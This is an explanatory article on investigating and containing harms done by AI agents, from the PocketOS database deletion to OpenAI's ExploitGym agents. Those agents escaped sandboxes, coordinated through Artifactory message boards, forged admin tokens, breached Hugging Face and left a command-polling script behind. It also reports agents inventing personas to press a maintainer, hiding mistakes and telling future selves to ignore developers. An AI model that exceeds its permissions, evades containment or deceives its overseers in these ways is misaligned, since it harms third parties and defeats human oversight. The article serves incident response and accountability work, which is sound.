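# Incident response and forensics when an AI agent caused the harm

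## AI agents, incident investigations and the meanings of "responsible"

An AI agent is a language model placed in a program that lets it take actions over many steps, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. When an agent does damage, people have to stop it, find out what happened, repair what they can and settle who is accountable for the loss, as they would after any computer failure or break-in. Incident response covers the practical work from detection to repair, and digital forensics is the collection and study of computer data as evidence. The established methods of both fields suit software that follows its code and people whom an investigator can question. An agent fits neither description well, because no programmer wrote code for the particular harmful act, and the agent will answer questions about its conduct fluently but its answers may have little to do with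 how the conduct came about.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness, which is the program around the model, supplies its instructions, tools, memory and permissions, and turns some of the model's text into action. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes how this works in the company's own coding agent. The harness combines the user's request with standing instructions and sends the result to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request for one action, such as reading a file or running a command. If it returns a tool call, the harness carries out the action, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. The loop ends when the model returns a message for the user, such as a note that it has added the file they wanted. OpenAI notes that one request can take many rounds,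 and that the main output is often the changes on the user's machine rather than the closing message.

A short request can therefore become a long chain of actions. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes a user who asks, in one sentence, for a bug fix in a program's login code. Without the user choosing any of the steps, the agent might open several files, run the existing tests to find the failures, change the code and test it again, then correct a style error and test a third time.

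A transcript is the ordered record of a run, including instructions, model output, tool calls and their results. It may include a chain of thought, the text a model writes as it reasons before acting or answering. Anthropic, which trains the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome in its guidance on testing agents. An investigator needs to look at both. An agent may finish by writing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

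Several parties set the limits on what an agent can do, often without coordinating. The agent vendor, the company that sells the product, decides which tools the harness offers and whether it pauses for human approval before a risky call. The deployer, the organisation or person that puts the agent to work, can tighten or loosen those settings. The deployer also determines what is stored on the machine, and an agent that can read files can read any passwords in them. Whoever runs an outside service decides what a given password allows its holder to do there. A written rule such as "never delete anything without asking" is more text for the model to read, so it may make the forbidden action less likely but does not block the call.

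The same request can lead an agent to act differently on different days, or even within the same minute. The model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, and the software that runs it usually picks among the likely ones partly at random. A different word early on can lead to a different command and a different result, which the model then reads before continuing. If a second run had a 99% chance of matching the first at each of 100 steps, its chance of matching all the way through would be 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. Runs can also differ because files move, conversations grow longer and companies update their models.

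### Ordinary incident response

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a general guide to handling computer incidents, Special Publication 800-61. Its third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), divides the response itself into detecting, responding and recovering. Preparation supports these three parts, and learning takes place throughout.

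Detection means monitoring networks, machines and people's activity for anything unusual and deciding whether it amounts to an incident. The response starts with triage, because a team cannot handle everything at once. The team then contains the incident, which means stopping it from spreading, and can do this before anyone knows the cause. Next, the team removes whatever allowed the incident or keeps it going, for example by deleting malware or disabling a stolen account. Recovery means restoring systems, typically from clean backups, and checking that they work. The 2012 edition of the guide put learning at the end of a cycle, but Nelson and colleagues want teams to share lessons as soon as they find them, since recovery now often takes weeks or months.

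Meanwhile, someone has to work out what happened. Nelson and colleagues ask for the sequence of events, the systems involved in each one, and the "underlying or systemic root causes". Forensic practice adds rules for preserving data, such as keeping a chain of custody, a record of everyone who has held a piece of evidence. Teams do not always follow the formal procedure, because few malware cases end in prosecution, but what they collect still counts as evidence. The findings go into a postmortem, a written review of what happened, why, and what will change. For major incidents, the guide also describes a meeting to hear from everyone involved.

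All seven of the guide's sample incidents feature an attacker. The methods themselves rest on assumptions that hold tolerably well for attackers, employees and ordinary programs, and that the guide has no need to spell out:

1. The program does the same thing when someone runs it again.
2. The log shows why it acted.
3. Investigators can question whoever acted.
4. Some person or firm answers for the act.

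Engineers depend on repeatability when they reproduce a bug or run malware on an isolated machine to observe it. An agent's behavior normally varies from run to run. Some ordinary programs' behavior does too, usually because of timing, but engineers treat that as a fault and look for the cause.

The assumption about logs is weaker than it looks, even for conventional software, because a log entry mostly records what a program did. To learn why, an engineer reads the entry next to the source code and finds the condition that triggered the action. A harness has source code too, but it gives only the general rule that the harness should carry out the calls the model returns. The reason the model returned a particular call lies in billions of numerical weights, which nobody can read as they would read code. The chain of thought appears to supply that reason, and may sometimes do so.

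Questioning works on people because they remember things, contradict themselves and have something to lose by lying. An agent also replies at length when asked why it acted, so investigators can easily start questioning it as they would a person without noticing. Investigators also usually find someone to answer for the harm, whether a suspect to prosecute, an employer to hold to account or a manufacturer to sue. But an agent has no money, job or liberty to lose, and each of the several firms behind it can blame another.

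### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments, customers and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent that PocketOS was using deleted the company's live database. Most of what the public knows comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day.

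According to Crane, the agent was Cursor, a commercial coding product, running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them, when it ran into a mismatch in login credentials. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The agent looked for an API token, a string of characters that authorizes one program to send commands to another, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he writes that he had no idea it could do more.

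The agent then sent one request to Railway, the cloud host that stored PocketOS's data. The request contained the token, the command "volumeDelete" and the identifier of a storage volume. That volume held the production database, which customers depended on, and Crane understood from Railway's documentation that it also held the backups. The deletion went ahead without a confirmation step. As far as PocketOS could tell, the database and its backups were gone in nine seconds.

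On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the missing data.

Railway's own account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the middle of this story. Abdelwahab prints the same command as Crane and agrees that an agent found a token on the user's machine, that the token gave access to the whole account, and that the call hit a production volume. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News much the same, as Leib reported in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026), and added that the request went to an older entry point that lacked the usual delay on deletions. These statements carry some weight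 because they embarrass Railway, which gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its dashboard but no time to undo one made through the older entry point.

Railway's version differs on two points. Crane wrote that every token had unlimited powers, but Abdelwahab lists some tokens that are limited to a single workspace or project, though he concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. Crane also believed that the backups had been deleted with the volume. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made them look unavailable on screen, and that Railway keeps further copies at another site. The often-repeated claim that the agent destroyed "all backups" therefore describes how things looked to PocketOS on the Friday afternoon.

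The nine seconds, the task, the credential mismatch, and the names of the product and the model come only from Crane. Abdelwahab also writes that the agent was trying to fix something unrelated, but Railway probably learned this from its customer, since it sees only the requests that reach it. Cursor and Anthropic were better placed to confirm it. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) found no statement from either, and Live Science published *'I violated every principle I was given'* while its reporter was still waiting for Anthropic to reply. The press coverage mostly retells the story and adds few new witnesses. It gives no reason to think Crane invented these details, and Railway confirmed the part of the account that it could check against its own systems.

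The story involves five parties that are easy to confuse. Leib's article, for example, describes Cursor as Railway's product, which would make one company answerable for both the agent and the storage.

| Party | Place in the chain | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Model developer: trained the model | How the model tends to behave |
| Cursor | Agent vendor: sold the agent built on the model | The harness, its built-in instructions and its approval steps |
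| PocketOS | Deployer: put the agent to work and gave it access | The task, the project's own rules, the files and tokens within reach |
| Railway | Infrastructure provider: ran the systems the agent acted on | What a token permits, and whether a user can undo a deletion |
| Rental firms | Third parties | Nothing that bore on the deletion |

The company that sells an AI agent may not have trained its model. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026), OpenAI's harness can work with models from other companies. When the seller and the model developer are separate companies, a contract connects them, and that contract can end. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying Cursor with models. The chain is shorter when one company both trains the model and sells the agent, as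 Anthropic does with Claude Code. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that Claude Code had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

Nelson and colleagues recommend that an organisation and its providers agree in advance, by contract, who does what in an incident, including who may shut down a service. This is sound advice for PocketOS and Railway, but it doesn't help the rental firms, which had no say in any arrangement about the agent.

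### Four senses of "responsible"

People disagreed at once about who was to blame. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"), reported for the French site Numerama that Crane held Cursor and Claude Opus responsible, while much of the internet blamed Crane. In his own post, however, Crane called the affair a Cursor failure, a Railway failure and a failure of backup design, and left the question of the model for a later piece. Cooper spoke of a "rogue customer AI", which presents the agent as the wrongdoer and the customer as its owner.

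Some of this disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because "responsible" has several meanings. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished them in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968) with a story about a sea captain who got drunk and lost his ship. As captain, he was responsible for the safety of those on board. He insisted that the storms were responsible for the wreck. Doctors found him responsible for his actions, meaning that he was sane. The courts held him responsible for the deaths and the lost property.

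Hart distinguished causal, role, capacity and liability responsibility. Causal responsibility means only that something brought the outcome about, so a storm can have it. Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position. Capacity responsibility is the ability to understand what rules require, deliberate about it and act accordingly. People have liability responsibility when the law may punish them or make them pay, or when others may justly blame them. Liability does not always accompany the other kinds of responsibility. For example, an employer can owe damages for an accident that an employee caused.

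Railway's servers would have responded the same way to the PocketOS deletion request no matter who or what sent it, because, as Abdelwahab explains, they treated the agent's request like one from any automated deployment job.

Suppose first that the sender was a clean-up script containing the wrong volume identifier. The script caused the deletion in the same sense that the storm sank the ship. It had no duties and no capacity to understand any, and nobody would sue it. Role and liability responsibility fall on the people who wrote and approved the script and the company that ran it.

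If a contractor had deleted the volume, all four senses of "responsible" could apply to him. PocketOS hires him to repair the staging environment, and he finds the token in an unrelated file, guesses that the volume belongs to staging and deletes it. He caused the loss, and he went outside the limits of the job his contract gave him. Unless he was ill or under duress, he had the capacity to know better. PocketOS could claim against him, even if it still had to answer to the rental firms.

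The agent has causal responsibility. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision". If Crane's account is right, this is fair in the sense that the agent issued the command. But the word "decision" suggests more than issuing a command, and the entry offers no evidence of anything more.

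Role-responsibility is harder to apply to the agent. Hart's roles belong to people who hold a place in an organisation and have duties to it, and the agent had no duties to PocketOS. It did have a task, and Crane describes written rules against destructive commands, so one can say that it did its job badly, much as one can of a lock or a guard dog. The duty to keep the work within bounds lay with the people and companies who set the agent up, sold it and gave it access.

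There is little evidence on whether the agent had the capacity for responsibility, and descriptions of it are inconsistent. Abdelwahab writes that the agent "decided that deletion was a reasonable step", and in the next sentence calls it a next-word predictor that did what such machines do. Railway has an interest in the agent being seen as unruly, because that draws attention away from the missing undo. Crane published a text in which the agent recited the rules it had broken, but this shows at most that it could restate them, and Hart's test also requires control. One breach does not show that the agent lacked the capacity either, since competent people break rules they understand. Whether current models have this capacity is an open question in philosophy, and an investigator can leave it open because liability does not depend on the answer. The agent owns nothing and a court cannot order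 it to pay, so any liability falls on the people and companies in the chain, in shares that depend on contracts and law. "The agent was responsible" is therefore true as a statement about cause and doubtful as one about capacity, and it does not help a rental firm recover its money.

The agent would also be harder to investigate than the script or the contractor. PocketOS could rerun the faulty script on a copy of the system and read the line that issued the command, and it could ask the contractor where he got the token and what he thought the volume was. A second run of the agent, however, might never look for a token. If Crane asked the agent what it had thought the volume was, the model would answer by rereading the transcript, with no memory of the moment.

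## What counts as an agent incident, and who must be told

Crane knew that an agent had deleted his company's database because the agent was working for him and he could read what it had done. Outsiders harmed by an agent may see only a stranger using a stolen password, or may notice nothing at all. Even the company running the agent can see the warning signs and misread them, as OpenAI did in June and July 2026. How people interpret an event affects whether anyone stops it, which team handles it and whether they must report it.

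### A working definition

An agent incident is an event in which an AI agent harms someone by taking an action nobody asked for. Harm includes lost data or money, a broken service, exposed private information, and the work of cleaning up or securing a system again. The PocketOS deletion is a clear example, since the agent had a different task and the rental firms lost their bookings.

"Nobody" covers outsiders as well as the people directing the agent. If a person deliberately uses an agent to cause harm, that is misuse, and investigators look for the person. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider plants instructions in a web page, document or message, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The attacker asked for the result, even though the deployer did not. Investigators then need to find the planted text, partly because other agents may be reading it too.

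In a software fault, the harmful action differs from the one the model requested. The harness might run a command twice when the model requested it once, and an engineer can find that error in the code. A near miss is an unrequested action that could have harmed someone but did not, because of luck or a safeguard.

It can be hard to tell whether an agent that exceeded its task did any harm. The *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times in July 2026, using several models and live internet access. The agents' task was to break into a simulated network, but in 10 runs they took a total of 19 actions aimed at real people and organisations. OpenAI (2026) describes one of these actions, in which its model GPT-5.6 Sol made a server containing attack code reachable from the public internet. This was a near miss, because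 the set-up failed and there is no sign that anyone connected to the server.

The worst case involved Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. An agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, so the malicious code was also a near miss, though a narrow one that depended on human vigilance. AISI found no resulting harm, but the maintainer had to deal with the invented people, and GitHub, which hosts the project, helped clean up what the agent left behind. That makes it a small agent incident by the definition above. AISI declared a security incident before it knew how much harm there was, which was sensible because a team usually has to investigate to find out.

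An agent that obeys a harmful instruction is a different problem from an agent incident. A useful test is whether a plain script that followed the instruction exactly would have done the same damage. If an engineer orders the deletion of the wrong volume, the script and the agent both delete it, and the mistake is the engineer's. The agent's failure to question the order is arguably a flaw in the quality of the product.

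By this test, an event is an agent incident if the instruction left the agent to choose the means or the target. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes agents whose task was to break into fictional companies and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A configuration error gave their machines internet access, and some of them broke into real companies. Nobody had asked for an attack on those companies, so these were agent incidents even though the error made them possible. An order from another agent does not count as a person's request either. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated over running unauthorised code on another company's system. A second agent then posted the word "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

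### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. It tested one of them, along with GPT-5.6 Sol, on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated computers meant to keep them off the open internet. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. The sandboxes could still reach Artifactory, a shared store of software packages that OpenAI hosted internally.

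According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents in separate runs began using Artifactory in May to leave each other notes. Some also found a way onto the internet. One internal team noticed both in late May.

On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The alert may have been easy to read as a sign that the test was working, since a hacking test produces traffic that looks like hacking.

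Late on 4 July, the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it went out of service. Responders who investigated the next day found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had gained administrator access. They took the system offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI then rebuilt Artifactory, told its maker about the flaw and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. The rebuild also wiped the message board as a side effect. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know at the time that the board existed, although other staff had seen it in May and again on 27 June. The repair would have suited an ordinary security hole, but it left the agents free to look for another one, and by 8 July they had internet access and a new message board.

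Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They exploited flaws in the company's systems and used login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. They ran commands on 41 of the company's servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure, and copied some private data and four private code repositories. Redwood Research, which later examined the transcripts, estimates that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

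Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Its staff had worked out from more than 17,000 recorded events that an autonomous system of agents was responsible, but they could not tell which model it used. They suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or one that anybody can download. They wrote of an "attacker" and reported the intrusion to the police. This was reasonable given their evidence, since only OpenAI's records could show that no person had ordered the attack.

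On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's own data. Two days later, a security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual use of credentials connected with Artifactory. Investigators traced the activity to another ExploitGym run, and nothing linked it to Hugging Face at that point.

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had stored in an account at a third company. When they warned Hugging Face, it replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same third-party account. The two companies had been separately investigating the same event. OpenAI announced its part on 21 July, and over the following days shut down the research model that had done most of the damage.

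Ordinary forensic matching of credentials, a server name and an account name connected the two investigations. Neither company had recognised the other's case from how the agents behaved. The match also took some luck, because it depended on OpenAI warning another company about leaked credentials before knowing why the leak mattered.

Most of the chronology before 16 July relies on OpenAI's own account, although the company hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings and the account reflects poorly on the company. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The timeline supports Axios' stronger criticism, since the alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, and the people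 who investigated it understood much of what they saw.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring, which reads the models' chains of thought, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the intrusion. That is plausible, but a missing alert was not the main problem in June. A new rule for the most serious alerts seems more relevant. Staff now have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. If the rule had covered the alert of 27 June, the run would probably have stopped, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real.

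People found the event hard to classify even afterwards. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) attributes it to a "malfunction", which suggests broken software, although the harness was carrying out the calls the model requested. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* dates the event to 11 July, an inference from Hugging Face's account, and lists OpenAI among those harmed. By the definition used here, the incident began no later than 4 July, when OpenAI lost a service through actions it had not asked for.

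### Searches of old logs

On 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 past evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day, when it found the first suspicious transcripts. Within another day it had found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500.

In the most serious incident, the fictional target's name matched a real company's web address, and agents in four runs took credentials from the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, an agent published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. In the third, an agent scanned about 9,000 internet addresses, broke into one company's application, and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

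The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July and reached two of them, neither of which had noticed anything. No victim had complained and there was no alert at the time, so the incidents would probably not have come to light without the search.

The search was incomplete, however. In a later assessment, Anthropic says the AI agent it had used to pick out relevant transcripts missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while gathering material for an outside review, and discovered a fourth incident from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The second search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.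 Finding the known cases again is some evidence that the method works, but the people who designed it already knew what those cases looked like.

Anthropic's search also affected other companies. Irregular, an outside firm, had built the evaluations in which Anthropic's incidents occurred. On 29 July, two days after Anthropic contacted it, Irregular told OpenAI about a similar event involving an OpenAI model. According to OpenAI, that model had also attacked a real website whose address matched a fictional target's name. AISI discovered its own incident on 28 July, through a routine security alert about data leaving a test machine, and told OpenAI on 3 August. A company whose model runs on someone else's system may therefore depend on that party to tell it what the model did.

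OpenAI's search has gone furthest back into its research and training runs. According to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), the company is working backwards month by month from the Hugging Face intrusion, and by late September it had notified dozens of outside parties. It started with cases in which its models may have got past someone's security controls, disrupted a service or otherwise harmed a website. It also found 53 instances in which agents had posted users' images at unlisted addresses on image-hosting sites. The cases also include what OpenAI calls "agent spam", where agents post material on other people's sites and someone has to remove it, so the number of parties notified is not the number of break-ins.

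### What companies choose to disclose

How an event is labelled can matter a great deal, as a case of agent spam showed. OpenAI's agents used a dormant German-language wiki as a message board and wrote roughly 18,000 posts there, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The public learned of it in September 2026 from researchers and journalists. The Next Web also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks.

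Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had regarded the wiki case as misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims or uses methods that its developers did not intend. It had handled the Hugging Face case as a security incident, with a standard procedure that includes telling those affected. The Next Web considers this a real distinction, because only the Hugging Face case had security consequences for a third party. But a wiki owner with thousands of unwanted posts has to clean them up however OpenAI classifies the case. The distinction also looks less clear now that OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the Hugging Face intrusion as a result of misalignment.

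On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six initial reports. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any employee can flag a case, which safety and alignment teams then assign to one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations take longer and will generally be the complex cases involving third parties. The fixed deadlines are therefore least likely to apply where an outsider most needs to know, although OpenAI says it may issue a notice before an investigation ends.

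The six reports include notes in which a model told its future self to ignore its developers' instructions, attempts to hide mistakes, and files that agents uploaded to public sites after being told to use only local ones. Several would be near misses or less under the definition above, but they are useful to have on record. OpenAI says it observed all six in the preceding six months, yet *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) dates the earliest example to October 2025. At least one case therefore seems to have been in the logs for months before it was disclosed. Forlini also notes that the framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can still choose not to disclose a case.

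### Reporting duties in law

Four sets of rules deal specifically with AI incidents, and none uses the concept of an agent incident. Whether they apply depends on the kind of system or developer and on the severity of the harm.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of "high-risk" systems | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | High-risk rules postponed |
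| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; a code of practice sets 2 to 15 days | In force |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Begins 1 January 2027 |

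The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, assess borrowers or act as safety components in certain products. General coding agents are not normally included. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in May the EU's negotiators agreed to delay them until December 2027 for most listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. On that timetable, Article 73 covers almost no systems yet.

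Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2025 and covers companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that the European Commission confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI about the German wiki but would not say when it arrived. Article 55 only requires companies to report without undue delay. The deadlines of 15 days and two days that Fortune attributes to it come from the code of practice, which also allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. It is less clear how the Act treats the Hugging Face intrusion. The Act largely exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market. An unreleased model did most of the damage, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which was commercially available, also took part.

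California's SB 53 has required reports of some incidents since 1 January 2026, so Fortune also goes too far in writing that no US legislation requires OpenAI to disclose such incidents. The threshold is high, however. A critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or the harm from a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over a billion dollars in damage. One further category requires no actual harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

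OpenAI's agents got past its controls, and ExploitGym was a test of breaking into software, not of deceiving OpenAI. Lawyers could still argue over whether the agents used deception and whether they showed a greater risk of catastrophe. The developer makes that judgment first and reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, so the law does not guarantee that the public or the victim will hear about the incident. New York's definition is close to California's.

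The deadlines also depend on when the developer recognizes the incident. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers it, and New York's 72 hours will start when the developer determines that one has occurred. OpenAI had its first security alert on 27 June but did not make the connection between its agents and Hugging Face until 20 July. A slow or mistaken diagnosis can therefore delay the deadline, and a company that never identifies an incident may never report it.

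The PocketOS incident falls outside all four sets of rules. The coding agent was not a high-risk system, nobody was hurt, and Railway recovered the data, so the loss is hard to call serious harm to property. The EU's GDPR counts the accidental loss of personal data as a breach, so it might have applied if the records had belonged to people in Europe. US state data-breach laws mostly concern information that an unauthorised person has obtained, rather than information that has been deleted. In smaller agent incidents, who is told will often depend on contracts and goodwill.

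Where Article 73 applies, the provider must investigate without delay, but must inform the authorities before altering the AI system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. For an agent, such alterations could include rewriting its instructions, clearing its memory, changing its tools or replacing the model. This limit on investigation does not prohibit switching the agent off. But a provider that wants to fix the problem quickly needs to copy the original configuration first, much as OpenAI's responders kept the old Artifactory storage before rebuilding the system.

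## Stopping an agent and undoing what it did

Before responders can stop an agent, they have to decide what to stop. The run they noticed may be one of hundreds working on the same task, and the agent may hold passwords that work from anywhere. It may also have left files, accounts or scripts on systems that belong to someone else. Responders also have to decide what to undo, because "rolling back" an agent's work could mean restoring a database, returning to an earlier version of the agent, or recalling an email, which is usually impossible.

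### What there is to stop

Responders can stop a single run, stop every run of a task, revoke the agent's access, or stop all use of the model, but each measure leaves something still to be stopped or undone.

| What responders stop | What that ends | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| One run | That agent's next action | Other runs, and anything this one left behind |
| Every run of a task | All agents with the same assignment | Agents on other tasks with the same access |
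| Credentials | Use of a particular password, key or token | Access through other keys, including any the agent made for itself |
| The model | Every agent that runs on it | Accounts, files and scripts already in place, which agents on another model can use |

No single party controls every way of stopping an agent. PocketOS could end its agent's run, cancel the Railway token and stop using Claude Opus 4.6, but only Anthropic could withdraw the model, and that would have interrupted every other customer who relied on it. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to step in, so stopping the agent could only prevent further mistakes.

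OpenAI used all four measures in July 2026. A security alert arrived at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and OpenAI's responders began ending the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In between, agents broke out of a container, took full control of the machine running it and created an administrator account on Artifactory, the shared package store. That account stayed in place until 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours after responders began ending runs.

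In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, shut down six groups of containers that agents had started, and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that had served as message boards. OpenAI also blocked ExploitGym from launching, cut the research environment's outbound connections and eventually removed Artifactory from that environment. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked down its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. After the main shutdown, staff identified one more version from the same family, which was little used, and they shut it down on 29 July.

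Ending the runs would not have been enough, because later agents could use what earlier ones had left behind. On 13 July, agents stole the key that Artifactory used to sign access tokens. Anyone with that key could forge an administrator's token. On 19 July, agents in a separate run found signing-key material and token-forging code that earlier agents had stored in a part of Artifactory that needed no login. They decrypted the key and made themselves administrators.

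These agents ran on a different model from the two behind the Hugging Face intrusion, so withdrawing those two models would not have stopped them. Cancelling the agents' tokens would also have failed, because they could forge new ones. OpenAI could close this route only by replacing the signing key or cutting off access to Artifactory.

The agents left some things behind on other companies' machines. On 11 July, an agent installed a script on Hugging Face's servers that checked a public dataset every five seconds for new commands, ran them and uploaded the results. Only Hugging Face could remove the script. Ending the agent's run would have left it in place, and any other agent that could write to the dataset could have used it.

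OpenAI is building a tool that can halt evaluations by task, type of agent or type of work, and a system that ends them if the on-call staff do not respond. These should make it quicker to end runs, but they will not find the keys and scripts that runs leave behind, so responders will still need an inventory of everything the agents created.

### Containment and evidence

Much of what responders do to make a system safe can also destroy evidence. OpenAI reimaged (wiped and reinstalled) the machines it knew agents had taken over, and began rebuilding the cluster they belonged to, along with a database and its storage. This was sound practice, because nobody can trust a machine that an intruder has controlled. But wiping a machine removes its files, scripts and command histories unless someone copies them first. Even ending a process loses whatever it held in memory, which for an agent might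 include recent parts of the transcript that the harness had not yet saved.

There is a strong case for copying files before removing them, as OpenAI's own investigation illustrates. The Hugging Face credentials that connected the two companies' investigations were among files that agents had stored in a publicly accessible account. Anyone could have found and used the files, so responders arranged to preserve them and then remove them from public view. If they had only deleted the files, OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn what its agents had done.

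Some measures contain an incident without losing much evidence. Disabling a repository that agents use to exchange messages can stop the exchange while keeping the messages for investigators. Cutting a machine's network connection limits what an agent on it can reach, and responders can then pause the machine and copy its disk and memory before wiping it. The order of containment and evidence collection should depend on whether the harm is continuing. If an agent is still deleting disks, responders should stop it first, even if that leaves a less complete record.

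The model is also evidence. OpenAI moved the affected versions into restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations. Restricted storage keeps them available in principle but limits who can test them again.

### What a rollback restores

A rollback returns something to an earlier recorded state. After an agent incident, people may want to roll back stored data, the agent itself, or its effects on the outside world, but rolling back one does not roll back the others.

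Stored data is the most familiar case. An administrator restores a backup, or a user opens a file's version history and picks yesterday's copy.

Rolling back an agent means restoring its earlier model version, instructions, memory and permissions. This only affects what the agent does next. A deployer can usually restore its own instructions and withdraw permissions, but it can go back to an older model only while the developer still offers it. Memory is easy to overlook. If an agent that keeps notes between runs deletes a production volume after wrongly noting that it belongs to staging, restoring the volume leaves the false note for the next run to read. Clearing the memory removes that note, but also any note that the deletion was a mistake.

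Effects on the outside world are the hardest to reverse. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which a harness can always cut back to an earlier point, from the state of the world, which the harness can restore only in part. Restoring only the agent can add to the damage. According to *ACRFence* (2026), an agent restored from a saved state makes different tool calls the second time, and safeguards against duplicate actions may not detect that these calls repeat earlier ones.

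*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, calls rollback the rarest capability in the systems it covers. One reason is that the harness must have already recorded which actions followed from which stored facts. Without that record, nobody can work out which actions to reverse when a fact proves false.

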